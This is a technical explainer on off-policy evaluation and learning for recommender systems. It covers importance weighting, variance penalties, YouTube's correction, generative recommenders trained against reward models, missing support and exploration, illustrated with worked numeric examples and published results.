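The ratio π / β is the importance weight. When we estimated the average rating over all user-item pairs, every pair counted equally, so the weight was one divided by the propensity. Now a pair counts in proportion to how often the target policy would show it.

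Suppose a news site has logged 10,000 displays of three articles.

| | Article A | Article B | Article C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy's probability | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Target policy's probability | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Importance weight | 0.125 | 2 | 12 |
| Displays in the log | 8,000 | 1,500 | 500 |
| Clicks in the log | 400 | 150 | 100 |
| Weighted clicks | 50 | 300 | 1,200 |

The logged click rate is 6.5%. The weighted clicks add up to 1,550, so the estimate for the target policy is 15.5%. Its standard deviation is about 1.2 percentage points, because most of the estimate comes from 100 clicks with a weight of 12 each. The weighted estimate would need about eleven times as many displays as a live test of the target policy to be equally precise.

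For the weights to be well defined, the logging policy must give some chance to every item the target policy might show (Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues, 2024, *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits*). A difference between the two policies doesn't by itself make the estimate causal (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*). As with propensities, a hidden confounder can still bias it.

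A company usually wants to know whether a new policy beats the one already in production. Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, estimate that difference directly by giving each logged reward the weight

(π_new − π_production) / β

Suppose the site logs 10,000 displays with each article equally likely. The production policy shows A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the new policy uses 45%, 30% and 25%. With the same click rates as before, the new policy's value is 10.25%, and the estimate from the log has a standard deviation of 0.29 percentage points. The improvement over production is 0.75 points, and its estimate from the same log has a standard deviation of 0.04 points. The two policies show each article with similar probabilities, so most of the random error in their estimated values cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

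### Overfitting to a few lucky clicks

Evaluating one policy is easier than searching for the best one, because training compares a huge number of policies and picks one with a high estimate, which may be high only by chance.

Suppose a logging policy records 1,000 displays. It shows one common item half the time and each of 100 rare items with a probability of 0.1%. Users click the common item 10% of the time and every rare item 5% of the time, so about five of the rare items will get a click. For a policy that always shows one of those five, the importance weight is 1,000, so a single click gives an estimated click rate of 1,000 / 1,000, or 100%. Training would select this policy over one that always shows the common item, although it would earn half as many clicks.

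Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, respond by penalizing policies whose estimates are uncertain. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, their method chooses the policy that maximizes

estimated value − λ × √(Var / n)

Var is the variance of the weighted rewards in the log, calculated with clipped weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The square root is the standard error of the estimate. With λ = 1 and a cap too high to affect these weights, the example becomes:

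| Policy | True click rate | Estimate | Standard error | Estimate minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always show the common item | 10% | 10% | 1.4% | 8.6% |
| Always show a rare item with one click | 5% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The penalty comes from a bound that holds for all the candidate policies at once, so searching among them doesn't invalidate the bound. The penalty also makes training conservative. A rare item that 30% of users would click could easily have the same single click in the log, and the method would reject that item too.

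Swaminathan and Joachims tested the idea on classification datasets with known correct labels. A simulated logging policy assigned labels to each example, and the training data included only how many of those labels were wrong. The table shows the average number of wrong labels on new examples.

| Method | Scene | Yeast | TMC | LYRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 1.543 | 5.547 | 3.445 | 1.463 |
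| Importance weights | 1.193 | 4.635 | 2.808 | 0.921 |
| Importance weights and variance penalty | 1.168 | 4.480 | 2.197 | 0.918 |
| Training on the correct labels | 0.659 | 2.822 | 1.189 | 0.222 |

The penalty cut errors by 22% on TMC and by less than 4% on the other datasets. With a different optimization algorithm, it cut them by 25% on Scene, so the benefit depends partly on how the developer trains the policy. Most of the improvement over the logging policy came from the weights rather than the penalty.

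### Inflating the weights

A policy can also get a high estimate without any lucky rewards. *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, by the same two researchers, gives an example that works like this. Suppose 1,000 users each saw one of 1,000 items, chosen uniformly at random. Each user's favourite item earns a reward of 2, and every other item earns 1. A policy that shows each user the item they already saw has a weight of 1,000 on every display, so its estimated value is at least 1,000, even though no policy can earn more than 2.

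As with propensities, the sum of the weights can reveal a problem, because importance weights should average about 1. On TMC, the policy trained with the plain estimate had an average weight of 2.8. When Swaminathan and Joachims subtracted a constant from all the rewards to make them negative, the policy learned to avoid the logged choices instead, and its average weight fell to almost zero. That policy got 17.3 of 22 labels wrong, which is worse than random guessing.

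With self-normalization, a policy can't improve its estimated performance by raising all its weights together. On the TMC dataset, the average weight with self-normalization was 0.94 and the policy got about 2.1 labels wrong, whether the rewards were positive or negative. Across the four datasets, self-normalization reduced errors by 4% to 14% compared with the plain estimate when both used the variance penalty.

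The self-normalized estimate doesn't split into a sum over displays, so developers can't train on it in small batches, which makes it awkward for large systems. Gupta and colleagues show that subtracting a suitable constant from every reward has an equivalent effect on training, and they derive a formula for the constant that minimizes the variance.

Jeunen and Ustimenko applied the same kind of caution on a large short-video platform by training policies to maximize a lower bound on their estimated value. In a 14-day test on 6.4 million users, this increased the platform's learned reward measure by 0.04% to 0.27% (95% confidence interval). A second method, which maximized a lower bound on the improvement over the production policy, increased the measure by 0.14% to 0.32% in a test on 14.8 million users. Neither test found a significant change in user retention. The two intervals overlap,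 so they don't establish that the second method is better.

### How YouTube's correction works

The YouTube recommender described earlier chooses from millions of videos. It is one of many systems that nominate candidates, which a separate model then ranks before users see them. Chen and colleagues built its training from four parts:

1. A recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one event at a time, summarizes the user's history as a list of numbers called the user state.
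2. A softmax converts the user state into a probability π for every video.
3. A second softmax uses the same state to estimate β, the probability that YouTube's existing recommenders would have chosen the video.
4. For each logged video that earned a reward, training changes the model's parameters in proportion to (π / β) × R × ∇ ln π.

R is the sum of rewards over the next 4 to 10 hours, with later rewards counting for less. ∇ ln π is the direction of parameter change that raises the logarithm of the video's probability fastest. Since ∇ ln π equals ∇π / π, the π in the weight π / β cancels and the step becomes R × ∇π / β. This step is the logged video's contribution to the gradient of the importance-weighted value.

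The team had to estimate β because several recommenders contribute to the same log, many of which the team does not control. Some of the recommenders always make the same choice for a given user. Suppose one of these handles 70% of displays and shows video A, while another handles 30% and shows video B to users in the same state. The second softmax would learn probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, as if a single policy had chosen at random.

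This is reasonable if, once the user state is known, which recommender acted is unrelated to how the user would react. If a recommender uses information missing from the state, the estimated probabilities can fail to account for a confounder. The state includes the page, the device and the time, which lowers the risk.

The model of β trains on every logged video, clicked or not. If it trained only on clicked videos, it would estimate the chance that a video is both shown and clicked. Dividing by that estimate would penalize videos for being relevant.

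A recommendation can also affect what the user does next, so the exact weight for a reward that arrives several steps later would include a ratio for every later recommendation and a ratio for how likely each policy is to bring the user to the current state. Chen and colleagues keep only the ratio for the current recommendation. This greatly reduces the variance but adds a bias, which is small when the two policies are similar. They also cap the weight at e³, or about 20.

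### Recommending a page instead of one video

This correction trains the policy to pick the best single video, but YouTube shows many at once. Chen and colleagues simulated a service that shows two of ten items, where one earns a reward of 10, another 9 and the rest 1. With the standard correction, the policy put almost all the probability on the best item and could barely distinguish the second-best from the others.

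They therefore model the page as K independent draws from the policy, with duplicates removed. If a video has probability p in each draw, it appears on the page with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K

Training now has to raise this probability instead of p. Differentiating it with respect to p gives the factor by which the standard update must change:

K × (1 − p)^(K − 1)

With K = 16, the values are:

| Probability in one draw | Chance of being on the page | Multiplier |
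|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 13.8 |
| 10% | 81% | 3.3 |
| 30% | 99.7% | 0.08 |

A video with a 30% chance in each draw is almost certain to be on the page, so raising its probability further gains almost nothing. The multiplier shrinks the update to almost zero, which leaves room for other good videos. In the two-item simulation, the new objective is highest when the best item has a 53% probability and the second-best has 47%.

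The derivation assumes that a user interacts with at most one item on the page, and that an item's expected reward doesn't depend on the other items shown. Neither assumption is quite true, since people can watch several videos from a page, and an item next to a very popular one may get fewer clicks than it would among weak alternatives.

*A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) treats competition between items shown together as a source of exposure bias, alongside differences in how often items appear. Suppose 4% of viewers click on a film when it appears beside a hit, and 10% do when it doesn't. If the old policy almost always paired the film with the hit, it would look unappealing in the log, and a weight based only on how often the film appeared wouldn't correct this. Choice models, which predict what people pick from a given set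 of options, can reduce both problems if they describe the choices well enough.

### YouTube's live tests

After an exploration test in which YouTube began to randomize some recommendations, Chen and colleagues tested the changes one after another on YouTube users.

| Change | Compared with | Viewing time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weights | No correction | No significant change | +0.53% |
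| Page correction, K = 16 | Importance weights alone | +0.85% | −0.16% |
| K = 1 | K = 16 | −0.66% | – |
| K = 2 | K = 16 | −0.35% | – |
| K = 8 | K = 16 | +0.15% | – |
| K = 32 | K = 16 | About the same | – |
| Weight cap of e⁵ (about 148) | Cap of e³ (about 20) | −0.52% | – |

The importance weights changed the system's nominations far more than they changed viewing behaviour. The share of nominations from outside the top-ranked videos nearly tripled, but people watched for about the same total time. Chen and colleagues interpret the rise in videos viewed as a sign of greater enjoyment. However, the average time per video must have fallen slightly, so the rise could also mean that people gave up on more videos early.

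Viewing time rose only when the method also accounted for the whole page. That gain can't be credited to correcting exposure bias alone, because the multiplier would help even if the log were perfectly random. The cap gives more direct evidence about the weights. Raising it makes the correction less biased, but it made the recommendations worse, probably because the policy overfitted to a few logged videos that happened to earn high rewards.

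Each successful change became part of the production system and influenced the log for the next test, so the gains can't simply be added together. The separate ranking model also decided which nominations users saw, which may have hidden some of the effect.

### Why the weights explode

To maximize reward over a whole session, a service has to multiply the importance weights of successive recommendations. Suppose each step offers two items, the logging policy shows each half the time, and the target policy shows one of them 90% of the time. The weight at each step is then 1.8 or 0.2. By a common rule of thumb, n weighted sessions contain about as much information as n / E[w²] unweighted ones, where w is the weight of the whole session.

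| Recommendations in a session | E[w²] | What a million sessions are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 610,000 |
| 5 | 11.9 | 84,000 |
| 10 | 141 | 7,100 |
| 20 | 19,800 | 50 |

Keeping only the first few ratios limits this growth at the cost of some bias. YouTube's one-step weight is the extreme case.

Showing several items on a page causes a similar problem. A service that fills ten places from 1,000 candidates can produce about 10³⁰ different pages, so most pages that a new policy would show have never appeared in the log. A developer can simplify the problem by assuming that a page's reward is the sum of contributions from each item in its position. The weights then depend on the probability of each item appearing in each position, which leaves only 10,000 item-position pairs. YouTube's page correction relies on a similar simplification.

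Gupta (2025), in *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, uses the exposure a ranking gives each item instead of the probability of the entire ranking. He bounds how much worse a new ranking could be than the production ranking, based on how differently the two distribute exposure. Training on this bound keeps the new ranking close to the production ranking when clicks are scarce. The guarantee depends on a model of how users click, so he also develops a method that limits how far the ranking can move even if that model is wrong.

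With a large catalogue, one recommendation can have an enormous weight. Suppose a service has 1,000 documentaries, the logging policy shows each one 0.001% of the time, and a new policy shows one of them 10% of the time. That documentary's weight is 10,000. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) argues that capping or otherwise shrinking such weights is often not enough, and describes grouping items into clusters to reduce the variance. If the documentaries form a cluster and the new policy shows no others, the logging policy shows something from the cluster 1% of the time and the new policy does so 10% of the time, so the weight falls to 10.

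The cluster weight treats the chosen documentary as an average one, so the estimate will be wrong if that documentary is unusually good or bad. Item embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar items close together, allow a finer version of the same compromise. The direct method, which is equivalent to imputation alone, instead averages a reward model's predictions over the items the new policy would show. These predictions tend to be least accurate for items with little logged feedback.

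### Optimizing whole music sessions

In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) tried longer products of weights on Yambda-5B, the Yandex music dataset. They defined a session as a run of consecutive recommended tracks. A track earned a reward of 1 for a like plus a tenth of the fraction played, and each later reward counted for 10% less than the one before. Tracks that users found on their own were part of their history, but the policy got no credit for them.

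The researchers first trained a model to predict which track the old system would recommend next, to estimate the logging policy. The new policy started as a copy of this model. Each logged track's importance weight was the product of up to ten ratios, one each for that track and the next nine, with the product capped at 0.5.

At the start of training, the old and new policies are identical, so the cap lowers every weight from 1 to 0.5. Equal weights have no effect, because the method divides by their sum. The correction begins to matter only when the new policy makes a logged sequence less than half as likely as the old one did. It then reduces that sequence's influence, but it never gives extra influence to tracks that the old system rarely showed.

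The researchers held out the last week of data and estimated the average session reward in three ways. One, the direct method, used a learned model of how users respond to tracks. Another, the doubly robust estimate, combined that model with importance weights.

| Training method | Importance weights alone | Direct method | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next recommended track | 1.307 | 0.528 | 0.605 |
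| Predict the next well-received track | 1.332 | 0.538 | 0.618 |
| Maximize reward, no correction | 1.290 | 0.532 | 0.613 |
| Maximize reward, one ratio | 1.411 | 0.539 | 0.625 |
| Maximize reward, up to ten ratios | 1.468 | 0.540 | 0.631 |

The version with up to ten ratios had the highest estimate on every measure, and using up to 15 brought no further improvement. Without a correction, maximizing reward did worse than predicting well-received tracks.

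The actual average reward in the held-out sessions was 0.586, which provides a rough check on these estimates. The model that predicts the next recommended track should behave much like the old system, so its true value is probably close to 0.586. For this model, importance weighting alone gives more than twice that figure, the doubly robust estimate is 0.019 above it, and the direct estimate is 0.058 below it. The doubly robust estimates for the two best training methods in the table differ by only 0.006, which is less than that 0.019 difference. Errors that affect all the policies equally would cancel when the methods are compared, but the errors may not be equal.

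Both of the more plausible estimates rely on the user model learned from the same log. Matveev and colleagues also used this model to improve recommendations without further training. For each recommendation, they simulated several possible sequences of eight tracks, then chose the first track of the sequence with the highest predicted reward. More simulations raised the predicted reward, but they used the same model to choose and score the tracks. They acknowledge that this isn't independent evidence of better recommendations, and they haven't yet run a test with live users.

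### Generative recommenders and reward models

Many newer recommenders generate an item's identifier piece by piece, much as a language model generates a sentence. Developers first train them to predict users' next choices and can then improve them with reinforcement learning. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the recommender generate a group of candidates for each user. A reward model, often the service's existing ranking model, scores them, and each candidate receives an advantage:

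(its score − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes candidates with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how GRPO also multiplies each update by a probability ratio. The ratio's denominator comes from an older copy of the recommender being trained, because that copy generated the candidates. The ratio resembles the importance weight in YouTube's system, but it corrects only for changes since the copy was made, not for which items the previous system showed when users produced the click log.

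The click log still shapes training because developers use it to train the reward model. In effect, these recommenders use the direct method. The reward model can score any item, including one that no user has seen, so there are no enormous weights to cap. But if it underrates rarely shown items, the recommender learns to avoid them. Zheng and colleagues proposed a way to limit extreme updates. It made training more stable, but the recommender can still learn from biased scores.

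In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a ranking model helps at the online retailer JD.com. They had a generative recommender produce candidates, then compared the position of the user's actual next item (1 is the top) in the recommender's own order and in the ranking model's order.

| Cases | Candidates | Recommender's order | Ranking model's order | Improvement |
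|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 15.8 | 15.3 | 0.5 |
| All | 128 | 35.6 | 35.9 | −0.3 |
| Hard | 50 | 30.1 | 18.7 | 11.4 |
| Hard | 128 | 77.1 | 46.3 | 30.8 |

Overall, the ranking model made almost no difference. The result was slightly negative with 128 candidates. Xu and colleagues think exposure bias is a likely reason, since a longer list includes more items unlike those in the ranking model's training data.

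The improvement on hard cases comes partly from how they are defined. A case is hard if the recommender placed the correct item outside its top third, so almost any other order would tend to move the item up. Shuffling 50 candidates at random would put it at about position 25 on average, five places better than 30.1. The ranking model's 18.7 is better still, so the model does contribute useful information in these cases.

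AdaGRPO uses the reward only when a case is hard and the ranking model clearly separates the correct item from irrelevant ones. Otherwise, it trains the recommender only to predict the logged choice. At its best point in training, AdaGRPO raised the share of cases with the correct item in the top ten from 11.0% to 12.2%. In a live test, it increased effective views of item pages by 0.43%. The filter takes the correct item from the log, so it can detect a misleading score only for something the user has already come across.

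Reinforcement learning can make a reward model's errors worse by searching for items with high scores. *OxygenREC-v2* (2026) notes that ranking models score unfamiliar outputs unreliably, so a recommender can raise its score without making better recommendations. Matveev and colleagues argue that two deployed generative systems, OneRec and an earlier version of OxygenREC, learn to agree with the ranking model instead of maximizing long-term reward.

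In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026), language models were trained with a collaborative filtering model's scores as the reward. That model could produce different rankings for different users when it ranked the catalogue directly, but the language models came to recommend a much narrower range of items. The paper traces this failure to the part of the score that all users share. An item with a high average score earns a good reward for almost any user, so a recommender can earn high rewards without learning much about individual tastes.

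Subtracting each item's average score from its reward, or standardizing the scores for each item, made the recommendations much more varied. But removing the average entirely can overcorrect, as weights based on popularity can.

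## Items that were never shown, and what randomized exposure adds

A weight can make one logged dislike count as a thousand, but it can do nothing about dislikes that had no chance of reaching the log. The corrections described so far therefore depend on the support condition, also called positivity or overlap. For an average over all user-item pairs, every propensity must be above zero. For the value of a new policy π, the condition is

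β(a | x) > 0 whenever π(a | x) > 0

where β is the logging policy. The logging policy can ignore an item completely, as long as the new policy does too.

### The 1,000 users without the dislikers' ratings

Suppose the service still shows the item to 40% of the 500 users who would rate it 5, but to none of the 500 who would rate it 1. The true mean rating is 3, and the log contains 200 fives and 800 blanks. IPS gives each five a weight of 2.5, so its estimate is 200 × 2.5 × 5 / 1,000 = 2.5. SNIPS divides by the sum of the weights, which is 500, and gives 5.0.

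A different population could have produced the same log:

| | The other 500 dislike the item | The other 500 like the item |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from the 500 users who could see it | 200 fives | 200 fives |
| Ratings from the 500 who could not | None | None |
| IPS estimate | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| SNIPS estimate | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| True mean | 3.0 | 5.0 |

Any formula that uses only the log and the propensities gives the same answer in both columns, so it must be wrong in at least one. A larger log wouldn't help, because it would contain more fives from the same group and still no ratings from the other. The doubly robust estimate would be 2.5 + 0.5m, where m is the imputed rating for the users who never saw the item. This estimate is correct only if m is, since the propensities can no longer correct an error in m.

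A developer who knows which users had no chance of seeing the item can still put bounds on its mean rating. The mean for the first 500 users, estimated from the weighted log, is 5. The mean for the others must be between 1 and 5, the limits of the rating scale, so the overall mean is between 3 and 5. The IPS estimate of 2.5 is outside this range because IPS counts users who couldn't have seen the item as zeros, and zero isn't a possible rating.

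Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, treat missing support as a problem of this kind and report a range instead of a single estimate. If only the limits of the outcome scale are known, the width of the range equals the share of the target policy's displays that lack support times the width of the scale. In the earlier news example, the target policy shows article C 60% of the time. If the logging policy had never shown C, the developer would know only that the target policy's click rate is between 3.5% and 63.5%.

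Khan and colleagues narrow such ranges by assuming that average reactions change gradually with recorded features such as age. Suppose a service shows a film only to people up to the age of 40, and 40-year-olds give it an average of 4 stars. If the average can change by at most 0.05 stars per year of age, it must be between 3.5 and 4.5 for 50-year-olds and between 3 and 5 for 60-year-olds. Researchers can use the logged ratings to find out if 0.05 is too low for people under 40, but not whether the average changes faster after that age, so Khan and colleagues suggest trying several limits.

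### Training when support is missing

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, show that missing support can badly mislead a system that learns which items to show. IPS gives every unsupported item an estimated reward of zero, and the effect depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Suppose the news site has shown articles A and B, with click rates of 5% and 10%, but has never shown article C. If a click earns 1 and no click earns 0, training selects B. If the developer subtracts 1 from every reward, A earns −0.95 on average and B earns −0.90, but C's estimate is still zero, so training selects C.

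The possible loss grows with what the researchers call support divergence, the share of a policy's displays that go to unsupported items. In their example, rewards run from −1 to 0, a good policy earns −0.1 and a bad one earns −0.7. If the bad policy shows unsupported items 60% of the time and each earns −1, IPS leaves out a loss of 0.6 and estimates the policy's value at −0.1. Training could then produce either policy, even with unlimited data.

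Sachdeva and colleagues study three ways to deal with this.

The developer can **restrict the actions** by forbidding every item that the logging policy could not have shown to that user and rescaling the other probabilities. In the news example, a policy of 10% A, 30% B and 60% C becomes 25% A and 75% B. IPS is then unbiased, but the service can never discover that C has a click rate of 20%. Every time it makes a recommendation, the service also has to work out which items the old policy could have shown. After several rounds of training, that means running a series of old policies.

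Developers can extrapolate by assigning a reward to each unsupported item. Assigning the lowest possible reward is cautious, but it steers the policy away from unseen items whether they are good or bad. A regression model trained on the log can give a better guess, but the method has no protection against the model's errors. The doubly robust estimator also extrapolates in this way, because it has only imputed rewards for unsupported items.

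A developer can keep the new policy near the old one by limiting support divergence to a small value κ. With rewards between 0 and 1 and κ = 0.05, missing support can change a policy's estimated value by at most 5 percentage points. But the new policy can't make much use of unseen items, however good they are.

This last method doesn't need a list of the unsupported items, because

expected average importance weight + support divergence = 1

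If the log covers only A and B, and the target policy shows A 10% of the time, B 30% and C 60%, the expected average weight is 0.4. The shortfall of 0.6 from 1 is the share of the policy's displays that lack support. A developer can therefore control support divergence by keeping the average weight close to 1, using only the logged propensities.

Sachdeva and colleagues tested the methods on an image dataset with ten labels and on credit-card data that they recast as a choice problem. They set every logging probability below 1% to zero and varied how many choices this removed. Plain IPS got worse as support shrank, and much worse when rewards ran from −1 to 0. Restricting the actions also did poorly and benefited least from more data. Limiting support divergence and using the doubly robust estimator worked well on both datasets.

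The researchers then gave the reward model fewer input features. The doubly robust estimator and the regression method became much less accurate, while the limited policy was unaffected because it uses no reward model. With the best limit, it labelled 88.4% of images correctly when 43% of choices had no support, and 85.2% when 81% had none. These results support limiting the policy when a developer doubts the reward model. But a catalogue of millions of items has far larger gaps than a set of ten labels, and a policy that stays near the old one collects little evidence about the items in those gaps.

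### Borrowing evidence from similar items and users

New items are an extreme case, because no user could have seen them when the service collected the log. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) distinguishes this case from those in which the old policy left out an item only for certain users, or always made the same choice for a given user. If some users saw an item, a model can use their reactions to make predictions for others, but for a new item it has only the item's features.

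Kishimoto, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions*, use the example of film thumbnails, which vary in the characters they show and in the position and size of the title. Suppose a service has logged these click rates:

| Characters | Small title | Large title |
|---|---|---|
| Man and woman | 4% | 6% |
| Man and child | 5% | Never shown |

If each feature adds a fixed amount to the click rate regardless of the other features, the missing figure is 5% + 2% = 7%. We can't check this assumption from the log, because the log would be the same if a large title covered the child's face and lowered the click rate to 3%.

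Kishimoto and colleagues relax this assumption by letting some features interact. This weaker assumption about rewards requires more varied data, because the log must contain the relevant combinations of those features. They combine their method with a doubly robust estimate for existing items and use a weight to control how readily the policy chooses new ones.

Matrix factorization uses feedback from similar users to predict how someone would respond to a film they were never shown. This assumes that the people who saw the film are typical of everyone with a similar history, which may be false if there is a hidden confounder.

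Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *From Waste to Discovery*, measured such errors in the short-video feed of the Chinese shopping app Taobao. The ranking model predicted 4.2% more clicks than users made in familiar categories, 14.7% more in categories a user hadn't seen recently, and 24.1% more when the service boosted those unfamiliar categories. Part of the overestimate comes from selection, since items scored too high are more likely to be shown. The direction of the error also depends on the training method. Taobao's model learns mainly from displayed items and overrates unfamiliar ones, whereas a model that treats missing feedback as dislike tends to underrate them.

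### Ways to give unseen items a chance

A service can also collect the missing reactions by showing items it would otherwise leave out. The simplest way is to fill some recommendation slots with items chosen uniformly at random. The fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN did this for seven days, according to *A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (2026), showing each visitor three randomly chosen items. Every item in the pool has the same known probability of being shown, so the developer doesn't have to estimate propensities.

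The service in the earlier example, which showed its top-scoring item 90% of the time and otherwise picked at random, used an epsilon-greedy rule. *PinDCO* (2026) describes a system that uses this kind of rule to choose between versions of an advertisement. It shows the top version with probability 1 − ε and each of the other n − 1 versions with probability ε / (n − 1). The method is easy to run and its probabilities are exact, but it shows a terrible alternative as often as a promising one.

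A service can avoid this by sampling from the model's own probabilities, which it calculates from the scores s:

P(item i) = e^(s_i / T) / Σ_j e^(s_j / T)

The temperature T sets how random the choice is. With two items that score 2 and 0, the better one gets 88% of displays at T = 1 and 73% at T = 2. A third item that scores −10 would appear only about five times in a million displays at T = 1. It technically has support, because its probability of being shown is above zero, but the service would learn almost nothing about it. If the model underrates an item because earlier policies rarely showed it, this method continues to show it rarely.

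Bandit methods account for the model's uncertainty. Thompson sampling randomly draws a plausible click rate for each item, given its data, and shows the item with the highest draw. Suppose one item has 10 clicks from 100 displays and another is new. If the method initially treats every click rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, it shows the new item 89% of the time. After the new item has had 20 displays without a click, that falls to 11%.

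Giving an unknown item 89% of displays would be wasteful. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2026) therefore adjusts the starting assumption so that a new item beats the current best with a probability developers choose in advance. The version launched on a thumbnail system with millions of users used a probability of 10%.

Upper-confidence-bound methods instead add an uncertainty bonus to each item's score and show the item with the highest total. This exposes poorly known items, but the choice is fixed between updates, so each item's probability of being shown is either 0 or 1.

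| Method | Items that gain a real chance | Display probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random places | Every item in the pool, equally | Known exactly |
| Epsilon-greedy | Every candidate, equally except for the top one | Known exactly |
| Sampling from the model | Items the model already scores fairly high | Calculated from the scores |
| Thompson sampling | Items with few data or promising results | Change with every update |
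| Upper confidence bound | Items with large uncertainty bonuses | 0 or 1 between updates |

Leaving some items out can give a smaller error than giving every item a tiny chance of being shown. When the 500 users who dislike the item had a propensity of 0.001, IPS was right on average but had a typical error of 0.72. If the service never shows them the item, the estimate is 0.5 too low on average, but its typical error is 0.52. With 100 times as many users, showing the item occasionally gives the smaller error, the same reversal that occurred with clipping. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) gives a minimum display probability above which including an item is sure to reduce the error.

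### YouTube's exploration test

Chen and colleagues at YouTube ruled out epsilon-greedy because random choices from the whole catalogue would probably include inappropriate videos. Their recommender instead looks up a limited number of its most probable videos, always returns the top few, and fills the remaining places by sampling from the rest of that list. This keeps out most bad recommendations, but the recommender can't choose a video outside the list.

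They first compared sampling with always choosing the most probable videos, using the same trained model for both. Viewing time didn't change significantly. This test measured how showing less probable videos affected viewing time, but not the benefit of learning from users' responses to them.

For the next test, they divided users into groups of 90%, 5% and 5%:

| Group | How the recommender chose videos | Data used to train its model |
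|---|---|---|
| 90% of users | Most probable videos | The 90% group and the first 5% group |
| First 5% | Most probable videos | The 90% group and the first 5% group |
| Second 5% | Sampling | The 90% group and the second 5% group |

Both models had the same amount of training data, but one also learned from how users responded to sampled recommendations. Viewing time in the second 5% group was 0.07% higher, a small but statistically significant difference. Only about one-nineteenth of that model's data came from users who received sampled recommendations, and Chen and colleagues expected a larger gain once all users received them.

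The second 5% group differed from the others in both its model and its use of sampled recommendations. The first test found no significant effect from sampling alone, but it could have missed an effect as small as 0.07%. The result therefore suggests that exploratory data improve a model, but it does not cleanly measure by how much.

### Measuring the long-term value

Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, ran a better-controlled version of this experiment on a short-video platform with billions of users. They trained one model on data from users whose recommendations included exploration, and another on data from users whose recommendations did not. Both models then served recommendations without exploration, so only the training data differed. User satisfaction was significantly higher with the model trained on exploratory data, and the difference kept growing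 over three months.

Exploration can also establish items that would otherwise remain unknown. An ordinary A/B test misses this benefit because both groups use the same catalogue, so a video discovered by one group becomes available to the other. Su and colleagues therefore split the videos as well as the users. In each group, 5% of users saw only 5% of the videos. For one group, the researchers reserved places for new and little-known videos. A video lost access to these places once it had enough positive interactions, and the researchers counted only the interactions it received afterwards.

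| Positive interactions earned after exploration | Period | Change in number of videos |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

The reserved places therefore helped find future hits along with videos that had small audiences. To test whether a larger catalogue matters to users, Su and colleagues removed a random share of videos for some users over four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. However, random removal takes away established favourites as well as new videos, so it doesn't measure the value of the newly discovered videos.

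Splitting the catalogue can also reduce how much new content people watch. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Isolation*, tested this at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, with the same recommendation policy in every group. Reducing the share of creators available to a group from 70% to 10% cut viewing of new and unfamiliar content by 12.3%. In a design like that of Su and colleagues, both groups have the smaller catalogue, so the comparison between them can still be fair, but the percentage gain might differ with the full catalogue.

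### The short-term cost

Replaying old data can measure the performance lost to exploration, but not the benefit of the new data that exploration would collect. In a replay of an advertising system, *Exploratory creative pre-ranking* (2026) reports a gain of 8.14% from ranking by Thompson draws and 9.51% from ranking by estimated averages, so the random draws reduced the gain by 1.37 points. In a live system the draws would also produce new data, but in a replay the data are the same whichever advertisement the method selects.

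Live systems can also take time to make up for the performance lost to exploration. *OptiCover* (2026) found that Thompson sampling initially chose photos much less successfully than a model trained on earlier engagement, but the gap gradually closed as reactions accumulated.

In *Breaking the Loop*, Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues (2026) boosted items on the YouTube Music homepage whose predicted click rates were uncertain. Over two weeks, the one-day measure of engagement with new releases rose by 7.75%, with no significant change in overall homepage engagement. The variety of artists fell by 0.95%. But adding the uncertainty estimate to the model without using it to choose items had already raised the same measure by 5.32%, so the boost itself may account for only a small part of the gain. The researchers can't fully explain the 5.32% increase.

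Fan and colleagues tried adding random items from unfamiliar categories to Taobao's list of candidates. Users encountered 0.12% more new categories and watched 0.17% fewer videos, but neither change was significant. The researchers then tried items from unfamiliar categories that the ranking model had scored highly in the previous 30 days but never shown. This increased the number of new categories by 3.47% and completed video views by 2.62%.

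Random exposure may still be useful for training. The random candidates in this test had to pass through the ordinary ranking model, so entering the list didn't guarantee a display. The test also measured how many new categories users encountered, not what the model learned. Recycling high-scoring items is a good way to widen what people see, but it can't correct scores that are wrongly low.

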